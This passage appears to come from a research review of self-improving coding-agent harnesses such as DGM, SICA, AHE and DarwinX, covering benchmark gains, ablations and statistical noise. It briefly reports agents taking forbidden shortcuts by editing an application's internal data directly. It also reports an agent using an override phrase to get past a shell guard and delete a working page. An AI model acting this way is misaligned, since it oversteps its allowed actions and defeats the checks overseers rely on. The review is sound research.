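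The SWE-bench change that Liu and colleagues print reflects the benchmark as much as the starting tools. The added code finds the names of relevant tests in the task, traces which code they run and gives the model this trace before it edits anything. Much of the new 475-line tracing file deals with autodoc, the part of Sphinx that generates documentation from code. Such a tracer suits the many Sphinx tasks in the set but has little use outside them.

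The same change adds a filter that removes unrelated edits from the finished patch. The filter keeps a file's edits if the task mentions the file's name or if the agent viewed a file with that name in the editor. Two other rules were meant to keep more edits, but neither can apply, because one looks for folder names after the code has removed them from the path and the other searches an empty list of test files.

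The filter also doesn't count files that the agent reads through the shell as viewed. If an agent uses `sed` to view and edit the only file it changes, and the task doesn't mention that file, the filter deletes the whole patch. The agent then submits an empty patch, which DGM's first addition was meant to catch. The filter can also remove new files from the patch, because the editor's `create` command doesn't count as viewing.

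Liu and colleagues mapped descriptions of both systems' changes by meaning. Most of MGM's changes concern reading tests and interfaces closely and checking the code against them. HGM's are more varied and include repeated testing, finding context, matching interfaces and adding tools. Some of MGM's consistency comes from agents copying one another. In one case, an agent that had learned to treat tests as exact specifications solved a JavaScript exercise, and its record then helped an agent from another lineage solve it.

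HGM raised the Polyglot score from 50.8% to 77.9%, while MGM raised it to 93.2%. When Liu and colleagues tested the resulting agents on SWE-bench Pro without further changes, HGM's agent scored 13.3%, slightly below the starting agent's 16.7%, and MGM's agent scored 26.7%. So the same starting tools led to different additions, some useful for a much wider range of tasks.

Experiments that change the model better support the idea that the gaps are in the harness. Liu and colleagues took the harnesses that Qwen had improved on SWE-bench Verified and ran them with two other models.

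| Model | Starting agent | HGM | MGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0% | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0% | 70.0% | 75.0% |

The changes helped both DeepSeek models more than they helped Qwen, which wrote them, so they can't just compensate for Qwen's own habits. However, all these scores come from the same 60 tasks, so additions that only suit Django and Sphinx could also have raised them.

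A model has to identify a gap in its harness before it can fill it. Qwen3-Coder-Next, a larger model built for coding, started at only 33.3% on these tasks, but MGM raised its score by just 8.4 points, compared with 10 for Qwen3.6. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen3-Coder-Next's weaker general reasoning made it worse at working out why the agent had failed.

### Starting with only a shell

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, describe an agent that starts with even fewer tools than DGM's. It builds on mini-SWE-agent, a widely used agent of about 100 lines whose only tool is the shell, and changes only the text that the model reads. The initial prompt includes an explanation that the model can write its own tools as Python scripts and run them from the shell. After most commands, the harness adds a reminder to reflect on the work so far and "decide if there are any tools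 you can create". The reminder also includes a warning that having basic shell commands is no reason to do without tools.

The agent discards the tools it makes after each task, so it starts each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with the same basic tools. Xia and colleagues sorted the tools it made by file name and mapped their code by similarity. Tools for editing, viewing and searching formed distinct clusters, though the editing tools varied considerably from task to task.

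The prompts suggested some of these tools, so their recurrence is weaker evidence for convergence than it looks. The initial prompt instructs the model to write at least a simple editing tool. When a command produces too much output, the harness suggests a tool for viewing fewer lines. The search tools are the only ones the agents added without such a direct request.

One of the editors can replace, insert or delete text in a given range of lines, and it prints a warning if the text to be replaced isn't there. The shell command `sed` prints nothing in that case and returns 0, so the model may believe that it has changed the file. ELITE's DeepSeek agent had to add exit-code reporting itself, while mini-SWE-agent has it from the start. But the model can't tell from an exit code of 0 whether `sed` changed anything.

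A search tool bundles several shell options into one short command. It skips folders such as `node_modules`, shows the lines around each match and stops after 20 results. Another tool finds definitions of functions and data structures in Go files, and every mention of a name. It meets the same need as SICA's symbol locator but uses text patterns instead of a syntax tree. Using the Go tool, the agent solved a task that the best earlier agent had failed.

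Other tools suit only one project. Open Library stores catalogue records in MARC, a library format for bibliographic data. Some of the files are binary, so ordinary text commands can't display them properly. For one Open Library task, the agent wrote a script that loads a MARC file with the project's own code and prints the fields related to language. No general starting kit would include such a reader, and the agent couldn't have known it would need one before looking at the task. Open Library's tools formed their own cluster in the map of tools for SWE-bench Pro.

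The table compares Live-SWE-agent with plain mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 to $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 to $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 to $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 to $0.48 |

All four models solved 16 to 24 more tasks out of 500. A shell alone was enough for most tasks, so lacking other tools was a fairly small handicap for these models.

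Xia and colleagues also tested parts of the method on 50 of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Version | Tasks solved | Tools per task |
|---|---|---|
| No tool writing | 62.0% | 0 |
| Initial prompt only | 64.0% | 2.92 |
| Initial prompt and reminders | 76.0% | 3.28 |

The agent wrote most of the tools without the reminders, but most of the gain came only after the reminders were added. Xia and colleagues think the reminders lead to tools that suit the task better. Being prompted to reflect after each command may also help the model even when it doesn't write a tool, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations. The 14-point gain is much larger than the 4.8-point gain on the full benchmark, so the result on these 50 tasks probably overstates the effect.

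The same instructions can lower a weak model's score. GPT-5 nano fell from 44.0% to 14.0% because it misunderstood the purpose of the tools and often got stuck in a loop. Xia and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more, but the full results support this only loosely, since Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score and gained no more than GPT-5 mini.

With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of 731 SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 43.6% for SWE-agent, which has human-designed editing tools and close to 7,000 lines of code. The difference is small, about 16 tasks, but a model that writes its own tools as it works apparently doesn't need human-designed ones.

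A newer model can also make lasting improvements to the same minimal agent. Ren and colleagues ran ELITE on mini-SWE-agent with Claude Opus 5.5, and six of the ten rounds produced a new version. The score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, from 70.0% to 78.0% on Verified and from 72.0% to 78.0% on Polyglot. They don't describe what Opus 5.5 added, so this run doesn't show which gaps in a minimal agent a strong model fills first.

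### Starting with a full harness

An agent that already has good tools should add something else. In *DarwinX*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested a self-improvement method on Monet, Salesforce's coding agent. The method can change both Monet's code, including its tools and control flow, and its skills, which consist of prompts, memory and written knowledge.

DarwinX limits how far a new version's success rates may fall below its parent's. It runs each task several times and subtracts the parent's success rate from the child's. The sum of these differences must be positive, and the total losses must not exceed a fixed tolerance. Suppose a parent solves three tasks at rates of 1.0, 0.6 and 0, and its child solves them at 0.8, 0.6 and 0.6. The net gain is 0.4 and the losses total 0.2, so the child passes if the tolerance is at least 0.2. It must then pass further tests before it can guide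 the search.

The best version for Terminal-Bench 2.1 has seven skills that the original Monet lacks. With GPT-5.5, it scored 83.2%, compared with 75.5% for the original. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of its improvement to skills for verification and for working out a task's "contract", the conditions that a correct result has to meet, but they didn't test the skills one at a time. Part of the gain may also come from reasoning effort, which was high for the evolved agent and at the default for the original.

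The gains were largest where the original agent had the most trouble with procedure. Success on machine learning and scientific computing tasks rose from 60.1% to 74.9%, and on data and database tasks from 83.9% to 97.8%. These tasks often involve long installations and several steps whose output needs checking. The new agent took twice as many turns as the original and used about four times as many tokens on six newly solved tasks, but it took only one extra turn on the 69 tasks that both versions could solve.

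These additions are mainly written procedures and checks, as the explanation predicts for an agent that already has good tools. There is less evidence of a shift towards memory. The DarwinX search keeps a shared record of what worked and what failed, but uses it to guide changes to the agent rather than to give the agent a new memory for its own tasks.

However, the shift can't be due to the starting harness alone, because MGM's agents made similar additions from a much simpler start.

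| Run | Start | Model | Main additions described |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM, SWE-bench | Shell and whole-file editor | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Finer editing, patch check, several attempts, summaries |
| ELITE | Shell and whole-file editor | Qwen-3.7-Plus | String replacement, syntax checks, test selection |
| MGM, Polyglot | Code adapted from DGM | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Interface inspection, written plan, test loop |
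| Live-SWE-agent | Shell | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Tools for editing, viewing and searching |
| DarwinX | Full coding agent | GPT-5.5 | Verification and contract skills |

Newer models may have less trouble with basic tools and more to gain from a better procedure. That would explain MGM's choices but not ELITE's, since ELITE's Qwen model was also recent and still improved the editor. The selection rule could also matter. A new editor affects nearly every task and can easily make some worse, while a written procedure for one kind of task is less likely to exceed DarwinX's limit on losses. None of these studies varied the starting tools while keeping the model, tasks and selection rule the same, so they can't show how much each factor contributes.

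Monet's move from coding to web browsing gives a rough idea of how an established agent adapts to a new setting. Zhang and colleagues let it control Chrome by writing JavaScript and tested it on 1,260 tasks in applications such as email and invoicing. The original agent solved 43.5% of them legitimately. It often took shortcuts, such as changing an application's internal data directly, which counted as failures. The evolved version, with four new skills and a revised prompt, solved 93.0%. The skills and prompt instruct it to work out what the result should be, use the application's own functions and confirm that the change was saved. Zhang and colleagues caution that safeguards in the software may also have reduced the shortcuts.

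## Which additions produced the measured gains

SICA's score on SWE-bench rose from 17% to 53%, and DGM's rose from 20% to 50%. Both agents gained a better editor and several other things over the same period, so these totals can't show which additions raised the scores.

### How to test one addition

The most direct test is an ablation, in which researchers remove one addition from the finished agent, or put only that addition into the starting agent, and compare the two versions on the same tasks with the same model. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the prompt, the token budget, the scoring and the rest of the harness must also stay the same. That can be difficult because removing a written skill, for example, also shortens the prompt, which may itself change the score. A test of memory needs a third version that receives raw text from earlier attempts, because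 any text from those attempts might help.

Both versions also need enough attempts. If they solve shares p₁ and p₂ of n tasks each, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Chance alone rarely produces a difference of more than two standard errors. For scores near 50%, each version needs about 800 attempts before two standard errors shrink to five points. This estimate assumes the two samples are independent; when both versions attempt the same tasks, the true error is usually somewhat smaller. At DGM's price of $350 for 60 SWE-bench tasks, 800 attempts would cost about $4,700. Comparing DGM's final agent with six copies, each missing one of the six steps in its lineage, would cost about $33,000, more than the $22,000 cost of the whole search.

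Testing additions one at a time can also miss gains that appear only when an agent has two components together. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) reports tests of eight of the 16 possible combinations of four components, chosen to separate each component's own effect from the effects of pairs, and then of three further versions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) covers all 32 combinations of five components and concludes that picking components one by one, keeping whichever helps most, is unreliable.

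### SICA's rise from 17% to 53%

Robeyns and colleagues published a SWE-bench score for every SICA version, but no ablations. A version's score is best compared with that of its parent, which isn't always the version before it. The rough utility estimate from the comparison of symbol locators also gives a probable parent for every version, though some may be wrong.

| Version | SWE-bench | Estimated utility | Probable parent |
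|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 17% | 0.593 | – |
| 1, Smart Editor | 14% | 0.598 | Starting agent |
| 2, Quick Overwrite Tool | 17% | 0.560 | 1 |
| 3, Diff-Enhanced Smart Editor | 22% | 0.600 | 1 |
| 4, Simplified DiffVerifier Tests | 38% | 0.573 | 3 |
| 5, Code Context Summarizer | 30% | 0.595 | 3 |
| 6, Input Normalizer | 37% | 0.618 | 3 |
| 7, File Edit Verification | 33% | 0.606 | 6 |
| 8, Minimal Diff Output | 27% | 0.613 | 6 |
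| 9, AST Symbol Locator | 47% | 0.639 | 6 |
| 10, File Edit Routing | 46% | 0.667 | 9 |
| 11, File Size Optimization | 44% | 0.643 | 10 |
| 12, Hybrid Symbol Locator | 44% | 0.670 | 10 |
| 13, Context-Sensitive Diffs | 27% | 0.632 | 12 |
| 14, Optimized AST Parsing | 53% | 0.657 | 12 |
| 15 | 51% | 0.678 | 12 |

The overall gain of 36 points is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for individual steps is weaker. The symbol locator coincides with a rise from 27% to 47%, and the standard error of that difference is about nine points. But this was one of 15 steps, and if no update had any effect and the steps were independent, the chance of at least one rise this large would still be about 23%.

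Version 8 probably wasn't the locator's parent either. The locator scored only ten points higher than version 6, or about one standard error. The later fall to 27% and recovery to 53% are also less strange than they look, because versions 13 and 14 both seem to descend from version 12, which scored 44%. Even so, trimming the text around an edit shouldn't lower an agent's score by 17 points.

The later versions provide better evidence that the locator helped, since all of them probably inherited it. Versions 9 to 15 averaged 45%, up from 32% for versions 6 to 8. Other updates could have contributed to the difference, but this is the strongest evidence for any particular tool in SICA's record.

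(The odd percentages are puzzling. One attempt at each of 50 tasks can only give even percentages, so scores such as 17% and 53% must involve repeated attempts, partial credit or missing results. If Robeyns and colleagues averaged several attempts, the standard errors above are somewhat too large.)

The scores of later versions lend some support to the view of Robeyns and colleagues that faster editing under the five-minute limit produced much of the early gain. Versions 4, 5 and 6 all seem to build on version 3, which had the diff-based editor. They scored 8 to 16 points higher than version 3, even though one of them only tidied up the agent's own tests, so version 3 was probably better than its score of 22%.

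But the average time per problem barely changed, from 130 seconds for the starting agent to 127 for version 3. That average covers all four benchmarks, so it could hide a larger saving on SWE-bench. Running the starting agent with a longer time limit would show how much of the gain came from saving time. The survey *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) mentions experiments like this, which change the test conditions to check whether the evolved harness keeps its lead over the original.

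The gains were much smaller on tasks that depend mainly on reasoning. SICA's LiveCodeBench score went from 65% to 71%, a difference well within the noise for 50 questions. In a separate run on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, SICA added components such as a symbolic calculator and a maths specialist, but its score hardly improved. The agent averaged 76%, while o3-mini, the model behind its reasoning sub-agent, scored 87% and 79% on the two tests by itself. The main agent often just passed the question to that sub-agent. This fits the view that the SWE-bench gains came from handling files and code more efficiently, which matters little for a maths question.

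The main run cost about $7,000.

### DGM's rise from 20% to 50%

DGM's final agent solved 50.0% of its SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. Zhang and colleagues report that OpenHands, a coding agent built by people, solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks with the same model. On Polyglot, DGM's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used during the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Selection probably explains part of that difference, because the agent with the best score on 50 tasks is likely to be both good and somewhat lucky. The SWE-bench score may be biased in a similar way, though less so because the test was larger.

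Agent 24, the third step of the winning lineage, solved 40.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, so the first three steps account for about 20 of the 30 points gained. Those steps added the patch check with its retries, line-range viewing and string replacement, and the scores don't separate their effects. The last three steps, which added history summaries and the choice among several patches, account for the other nine or ten points. That smaller gain is about 1.9 standard errors and came with up to three full attempts per task, so the compute objection applies to it.

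Zhang and colleagues also ran three altered versions of the search.

| Version of the search | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent does all the editing | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent, no archive | 23.0% | 14.0% |

These ablations change the search rather than remove individual tools. Each search writes its own series of agents, so its final agent can have different tools from DGM's, or different versions of the same tools. To test string replacement, Zhang and colleagues would have had to remove it from a finished agent and leave everything else in place. The results do show that an archive is valuable, since the search without one barely improved on the starting agent. They also show that most of the gain doesn't require self-editing. The starting agent never got a better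 editor for its own work but still produced an agent that scored 39.0%.

The full search also cost more, about $22,000 on SWE-bench compared with about $10,000 for each of the last two searches in the table. All of them had 80 rounds, but more of the full system's agents worked and so went on to the longer tests. The table doesn't show what the cheaper searches would have found with another $12,000.

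### DGM's agents with other models and tasks

Running a finished agent with another model or on another benchmark tests whether its additions help outside the conditions in which it evolved. Zhang and colleagues compared the starting agent with the evolved ones in several new settings.

| Evolved on | Tested on | Model in the test | Starting agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
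| SWE-bench | SWE-bench | o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot | Polyglot | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench | Polyglot | Not stated | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench | Not stated | 20.0% | 24.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor in the starting harness, but gained 40.5 points in the evolved one. Something in the starting harness clearly limited its performance, but this result doesn't show what, because the evolved harness contains all six changes. For instance, if the model had often submitted patches that changed only tests, the patch check alone could have produced much of the gain.

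The Polyglot agent's gains of 1.3 and 1.2 points with other models are too small to support the claim that the improvements work across models, although Zhang and colleagues interpret them as further evidence for it. The agent's score more than doubled with o3-mini, the model it evolved with, so its additions may mainly have made up for o3-mini's weaknesses in that harness.

The last two rows show that better editing alone can't account for the SWE-bench gain. Both evolved agents can view a range of lines and replace exact text. The SWE-bench agent kept nearly all of its advantage on Polyglot, where the agent evolved on that benchmark scored 30.7%. But the Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, far below agent 24's 40.5%, even though its editor is much the same. The patch check may have mattered more than its simple code suggests, or the Polyglot agent's test loop may have interfered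 with its work on SWE-bench.

### Agentic Harness Engineering

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested additions separately in *Agentic Harness Engineering*. Their system, AHE, starts from an agent whose only tool is a shell. It stores each type of component in its own files, including the system prompt, tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps). Researchers can therefore move one type of component into the starting agent without the others.

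Each round has four parts:

1. The agent attempts all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 twice.
2. A second agent reads the records and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
3. A third agent edits the harness. For every edit, it names the evidence and predicts which tasks the edit will fix and which it may break.
4. After the next round of attempts, the system compares these predictions with the results and rolls back edits that didn't work.

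All three agents used GPT-5.4. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex, a human-designed agent, scored 71.9%. Two other automatic methods started from the same agent but did not change its tools or middleware. One wrote a playbook for the agent to read and scored 68.9%, while the other reinforced successful sequences of tool calls and scored 72.3%.

Lin and colleagues then added each type of evolved component to the starting agent separately. The third column shows the change in overall score as a number of tasks.

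| Version | All 89 tasks | Change in tasks solved | Hard (30) | Medium (55) | Easy (4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 69.7% | – | 51.7% | 78.2% | 87.5% |
| Memory only | 75.3% | +5 | 63.3% | 83.6% | 50.0% |
| Tools only | 73.0% | +3 | 46.7% | 87.3% | 75.0% |
| Middleware only | 71.9% | +2 | 50.0% | 81.8% | 100.0% |
| System prompt only | 67.4% | −2 | 46.7% | 78.2% | 75.0% |
| All four | 77.0% | +6.5 | 53.3% | 88.2% | 100.0% |

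The memory consists of 12 lessons from cases that had caused trouble, such as to leave a safety margin on performance targets. The evolved tool is still a shell, now 1,364 lines long, and it shows the model hints about the task's requirements from nearby files. The middleware makes the agent run one more check, modelled on the benchmark's own, before it finishes. The system prompt gained 79 lines of general rules.

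The effects are +5.6 percentage points for memory, +3.3 for tools, +2.2 for middleware and −2.3 for the prompt. Lin and colleagues point out that the three gains sum to 11.1 points, but the complete harness gained only 7.3. The gains don't have to add up, because they can overlap. If the memory and the middleware each lead the agent to check its output format, both may fix the same two tasks, and having both still fixes only two. Lin and colleagues think the overlap also does harm, because the memory, middleware and prompt all encourage a final verification, and repeated checks use up turns that long tasks need. The Hard column fits this explanation, since memory alone solved 19 of those tasks and the complete harness averaged 16.

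But the complete harness also includes the new prompt, so the sum should include its −2.3 points. The total is then 8.8 points, only 1.5 more than the measured gain. That difference is little more than one task, so the overall scores are weak evidence that the components interfere with each other.

The individual effects are uncertain too. The percentages are consistent with one run of each single-component version and two of the starting agent. *Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0* gives a rough measure of how much results vary between runs. In five runs of an unchanged agent with Claude Opus 4.6, 21 of the 89 tasks passed in some runs and failed in others. Based on those tasks' pass rates, the number of tasks solved per run should have a standard deviation of slightly more than two. If GPT-5.4 varies as much, the difference between a single run and the average of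 two has a standard deviation of between two and three tasks. Chance would then be somewhat unlikely to produce memory's gain of five tasks, but it could easily explain the effects of the other three components.

The 77.0% total is also subject to selection bias, because Lin and colleagues chose it as the best of ten scores on the same tasks they used to report it. The score had fallen from 75.8% to 73.0% before reaching 77.0%. With the same estimate of noise, the best of ten equally good versions would score about 2.5 to 3 points above their true average. Since AHE's versions did improve, the bias should be smaller, but it could still be a noticeable part of the 7.3-point gain.

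### What the task records add

Records of individual attempts can show causes that overall scores can't. In one task, the agent must render a picture and save it to a file. Before AHE's fifth round, the agent produced the right picture in both attempts, checked it and then deleted it while cleaning up. The fifth version added a prompt rule against such deletions and a guard in the shell tool. The guard records which files the agent names in a successful final check and blocks later commands that would delete them.

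Both attempts then succeeded. The agent tried to delete the picture despite the rule in the prompt, but the guard stopped it. The gain on this task therefore came from the guard.

Its first version let the agent override it by adding a special phrase to the command. In a task about setting up a web server, the agent used the phrase to delete a working page. The eighth version no longer lets the agent use the phrase to remove finished work, and successes on that task rose from zero out of two attempts to two out of two.

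AHE tried to link edits to results more systematically by having its editing agent predict which tasks would start to pass or fail. When the agent predicted that a task would start to pass, it was right 33.7% of the time, compared with 6.5% for random guesses, and it predicted about half of the tasks that did start to pass. It was much worse at predicting which tasks would start to fail. Only five of its 43 warnings came true, and 40 other tasks started to fail without a warning. Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that a particular edit caused the change, because several edits enter the harness in the same round and some tasks change their result by chance.

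### AHE on other tasks and models

On SWE-bench Verified, the evolved harness scored 75.6% and the starting agent 75.2%. The difference is two tasks in 500, which is too small to show that the evolved harness helped the agent solve more of these tasks. The evolved harness used 12% fewer tokens, so it may have cost less to run.

Without further changes, the harness also raised other models' scores on Terminal-Bench. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 51.7% to 61.8%, Qwen-3.6-Plus from 56.2% to 62.5% and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 36.5% to 41.6%. These results are useful because the researchers didn't choose the harness based on its performance with these models. But the harness may still be suited to these 89 tasks in particular.

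With GPT-5.4 itself, the gain was 7.3 points at the "high" reasoning setting, which AHE used during its search, but only 2.3 points at the settings above and below it. Lin and colleagues suspect that the harness's step and time limits suited only the "high" setting. The researchers also chose among the ten versions by their results at that setting, which may have widened the gap by inflating only the gain there.

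### Written skills as the most consistent help

*Designing Self-evolving Coding Agents for Terminal-Bench 2.0* uses the same benchmark, but its results favour different components. The researchers started with an agent that had a shell, a Python interpreter and a tool for submitting its work. They let their system change only one type of component at a time. The system never saw test results, so a model had to judge from the records what had gone wrong. Most scores are averages of three to five runs.

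| What the system could change | With a limit or light guidance | Without a limit or with detailed guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65.91% | – |
| System prompt | 66.02% | 60.13% |
| Memory | 65.11% | 60.46% |
| Tools | 59.37% | – |
| Skills | 70.58% | 68.23% |

A skill here is a short guide to a subject, such as debugging memory errors in C. The prompt lists only the skill's name and a one-line description, and the agent opens the full text if the skill seems useful. The agent had at most three skills available and opened at least one on about a third of the tasks.

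Raising the limit to six skills brought the average to 72.21% across five searches, which wrote quite different skills and scored between 69.65% and 74.77%. All five beat the original agent, so the benefit of skills is better supported than that of any single component in AHE. But the scores varied by about five points, so a single search is a poor basis for comparing component types.

The two projects' results on memory and tools seem to conflict because the projects used these terms for different things. AHE's memory held specific lessons from graded attempts, while the other system's memory held advice such as "always submit your answer", which a strong model doesn't need. AHE's lessons were closer to what the other project called skills. For tools, AHE improved the shell the agent already used, while the other system added separate tools, including `Verify()`, which the agent often called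 without checking much. Specific knowledge helped in both projects, whichever component held it.

Human researchers produced the last part of the second project's gain. After studying failed attempts, they wrote a skill that prompts the agent to check its assumptions, such as whether it chose the right way to scale image data. The skill raised the score from 72.21% to 74.27%, and an instruction to read it before finishing raised the score to 76.47%. When a generic checklist replaced the skill, the same instruction gave 68.24%, which is below the starting score, so verification can help or hurt depending on what the agent checks.

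(Some of these scores may use a smaller set of tasks. The final 76.47% is exactly 65 out of 85, although the benchmark has 89 tasks. The researchers also report that 85.88% of tasks passed at least once in five runs, which is 73 out of 85, while their own list has 73 out of 89, or 82.0%. If the original agent's score covers all 89 tasks and the later ones don't, the gain is overstated.)

### Other tests of single components

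The clearest evidence on file editing tools is still the experiment by Yang and colleagues, in which SWE-agent solved far fewer tasks without its edit command. No published test of SICA or DGM isolates a tool's effect this well. The closest equivalent for tools in general is Live-SWE-agent's gains of three to five points, though the prompts telling it to reflect may have contributed.

Evidence from outside coding also suggests that changes to code can achieve more than changes to prompts. *MemPro* (2026) describes a system that improves an agent's memory by editing both its prompts and its code. On LoCoMo, a test of memory over long conversations, a variant that could edit only prompts did clearly worse. This agrees with AHE's result for prompts. But the two versions differed in what the search could edit, so, like DGM's ablations, the comparison doesn't measure the value of any particular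 addition.

*Self-Harness* reports larger gains than AHE, from 18.0% to 36.7% with Qwen3.5 and from 46.1% to 57.0% with GLM-5. Each gain is the combined effect of a group of edits. The Qwen edits, for example, deal with missing output files, retries and tool errors. The retained edits matched each model's most common failures, so the value of an addition probably depends on the model.

This also limits how far the 2025 results apply to current agents. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared harnesses with two recent models and found that the choice of harness changed the share of tasks solved by at most eight percentage points, though it changed token costs by a factor of up to 40. The shell-only mini-SWE-agent now scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *Can Coding Agents Sustain Continual Evolution without Forgetting?* (2026). A current model can therefore solve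 far more of these tasks without a special editor or symbol locator than SICA and DGM solved with their additions.

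## Why agents reinvent features of human-designed harnesses

The agents of 2025 kept building a special editor, which a current model may hardly need, and it closely resembled editors that people had already built. At least four explanations are plausible.

| Explanation | Premise | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared needs | Any model that writes text and has a limited context has to make small edits, find code and check its work | Agents add the same functions whatever their model, but with different names and rules |
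| Recall | The models had learned about existing agents in training | Agents also copy arbitrary details, and seldom add anything new |
| Familiarity | Models work better with interfaces they practised on in training | Familiar interfaces score higher and survive, and each model family favours its own |
| Steering | People's prompts, starting tools and benchmarks point towards certain additions | A different prompt or benchmark leads to different additions, even with the same model |

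These explanations can all be true at once. Engineers may have built an editor to meet a real need, a model may then have learned about that editor, and a benchmark may have rewarded the agent for rebuilding it. Asking which part of a match each explanation accounts for is more useful than choosing one of them.

### Convergent evolution and common descent

Biologists have the same problem when two species share a feature. Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens that focuses an image on a retina, but their last common ancestor lacked such eyes. This is an example of convergent evolution, in which two lineages evolve a similar feature separately, in this case presumably because sharp vision is useful to both.

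Human and octopus eyes differ in their details. In a human eye, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a gap in it, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus's eye, they run behind the retina and need no gap. Fish have the blind spot too, although it doesn't benefit them. They and humans inherited it from a common ancestor.

When two tools do the same job, that can be evidence that they were built to meet the same need, but arbitrary details they share are evidence that they came from the same source. The argument names in an editor are arbitrary, because the Python code would run just as well with `before` in place of `old_str`.

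Suppose a designer has five equally plausible choices for each of six names in an editor. Two editors designed independently would match on all six names with a probability of 1/5⁶, or one in 15,625, no matter how much both agents needed an editor. If both designs drew on a common source, the same match would be almost certain. The common source would also explain why the editors have the same functions, so the shared functions would no longer be good evidence that the agents needed them.

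### DGM's editors and Anthropic's tool

Anthropic released a text editor tool on 22 October 2024, together with the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that wrote DGM's modifications. Zhang and colleagues were writing their paper in April 2025, about six months later.

| Detail | Anthropic's tool | DGM, SWE-bench | DGM, Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option to view part of a file | `view_range` | `view_range` | `view_range` |
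| −1 as the end of the range | End of the file | End of the file | No rule |
| Command to replace text | `str_replace` | `str_replace` | `str_replace` |
| Its arguments | `old_str`, `new_str` | `old_str`, `new_str` | `old_str`, `new_str` |
| Old text that isn't unique | Error | Error | Error |
| Arguments of `insert` | `insert_line`, `new_str` | – | `insert_line`, `new_str` |
| Place of inserted text | After the given line, with 0 for the top | – | Before the line at first, later after it, never 0 |
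| Command to undo an edit | `undo_edit` | – | `undo_edit` |

The Polyglot editor uses all the argument names from Anthropic's tool. Both use `new_str` for inserted text, although there is no old text to contrast it with. The later change to `insert` adopted Anthropic's convention but left out line 0, which that convention needs. This looks more like imperfect recall than an engineering decision.

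DGM's starting tools also derive from Anthropic's. The descriptions of the shell and the editor share whole sentences with Anthropic's, including one about state that persists across "discussions with the user", although DGM's agent has no user to talk to. The starting editor is almost certainly Anthropic's editor with some commands removed and one that overwrites files added. The agents then added back most of the missing commands.

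The feature suggestion that led to string replacement has a similar leftover. It describes replacing an exact substring but also requires `old_str` to "match consecutive lines uniquely", just as Anthropic's description requires it to match one or more consecutive lines. A substring doesn't have to consist of whole lines, and the agent's code doesn't enforce the rule.

It is less clear how the models knew this interface. According to their developers, the training data ended in April 2024 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and in October 2023 for o1, so neither model should have read the tool's documentation. Claude could have known the tool anyway, because Anthropic describes its schema as built into the model. o1 may have found the names in its input, which included the agent's code and the record of a failed attempt. That record may have shown Claude trying to call a command that the editor lacked,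 but this is only a guess.

SICA shows that the model alone doesn't determine the interface. It also relied mainly on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its starting tools had names such as `overwrite_file`, and the editing tools it built included one called `diff_patch_edit`. The same model rebuilt Anthropic's interface only when it started from a cut-down version of it, so recalling that interface seems to depend on a cue in the starting code.

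Common descent therefore explains the names and many of the rules of DGM's editors. SICA is better evidence that agents need smaller edits, because it met that need with a different interface. ELITE's string replacement is weaker evidence, even though a Qwen model wrote it, because ELITE started from a harness like DGM's and may have had the same cue.

### Interfaces that models already know

The parameter names could still matter, because Claude may make fewer mistakes with an editor that uses `old_str` if it was trained with that name. An agent that happened to choose that name would then score higher and be more likely to become a parent of new agents.

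Some of DGM's results fit this. The evolved SWE-bench harness helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet far more than o3-mini. But the Polyglot harness, whose editor has even more of Anthropic's interface, barely helped two Claude models on Polyglot. The harnesses also have different workflows, so neither result isolates the effect of the names.

Hashline, an editing method that tags each line with a short code, is a better test because it was new to the models. Most of them edited about as well with it as with string replacement, although nwyin's models did worse with it in Python. Models can evidently learn an unfamiliar format from its description, at least for small edits.

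DGM's selection was also too noisy to reliably favour a slightly more familiar interface. Most agents attempted 60 tasks, so the difference in score between two agents that each solve about half has a standard error of about nine percentage points. Familiar names would have to raise scores by far more than a few points for the agents using them to win consistently. Familiarity may well affect how models use their tools, but it is a weak explanation for why these tools survived.

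### What the designers suggested

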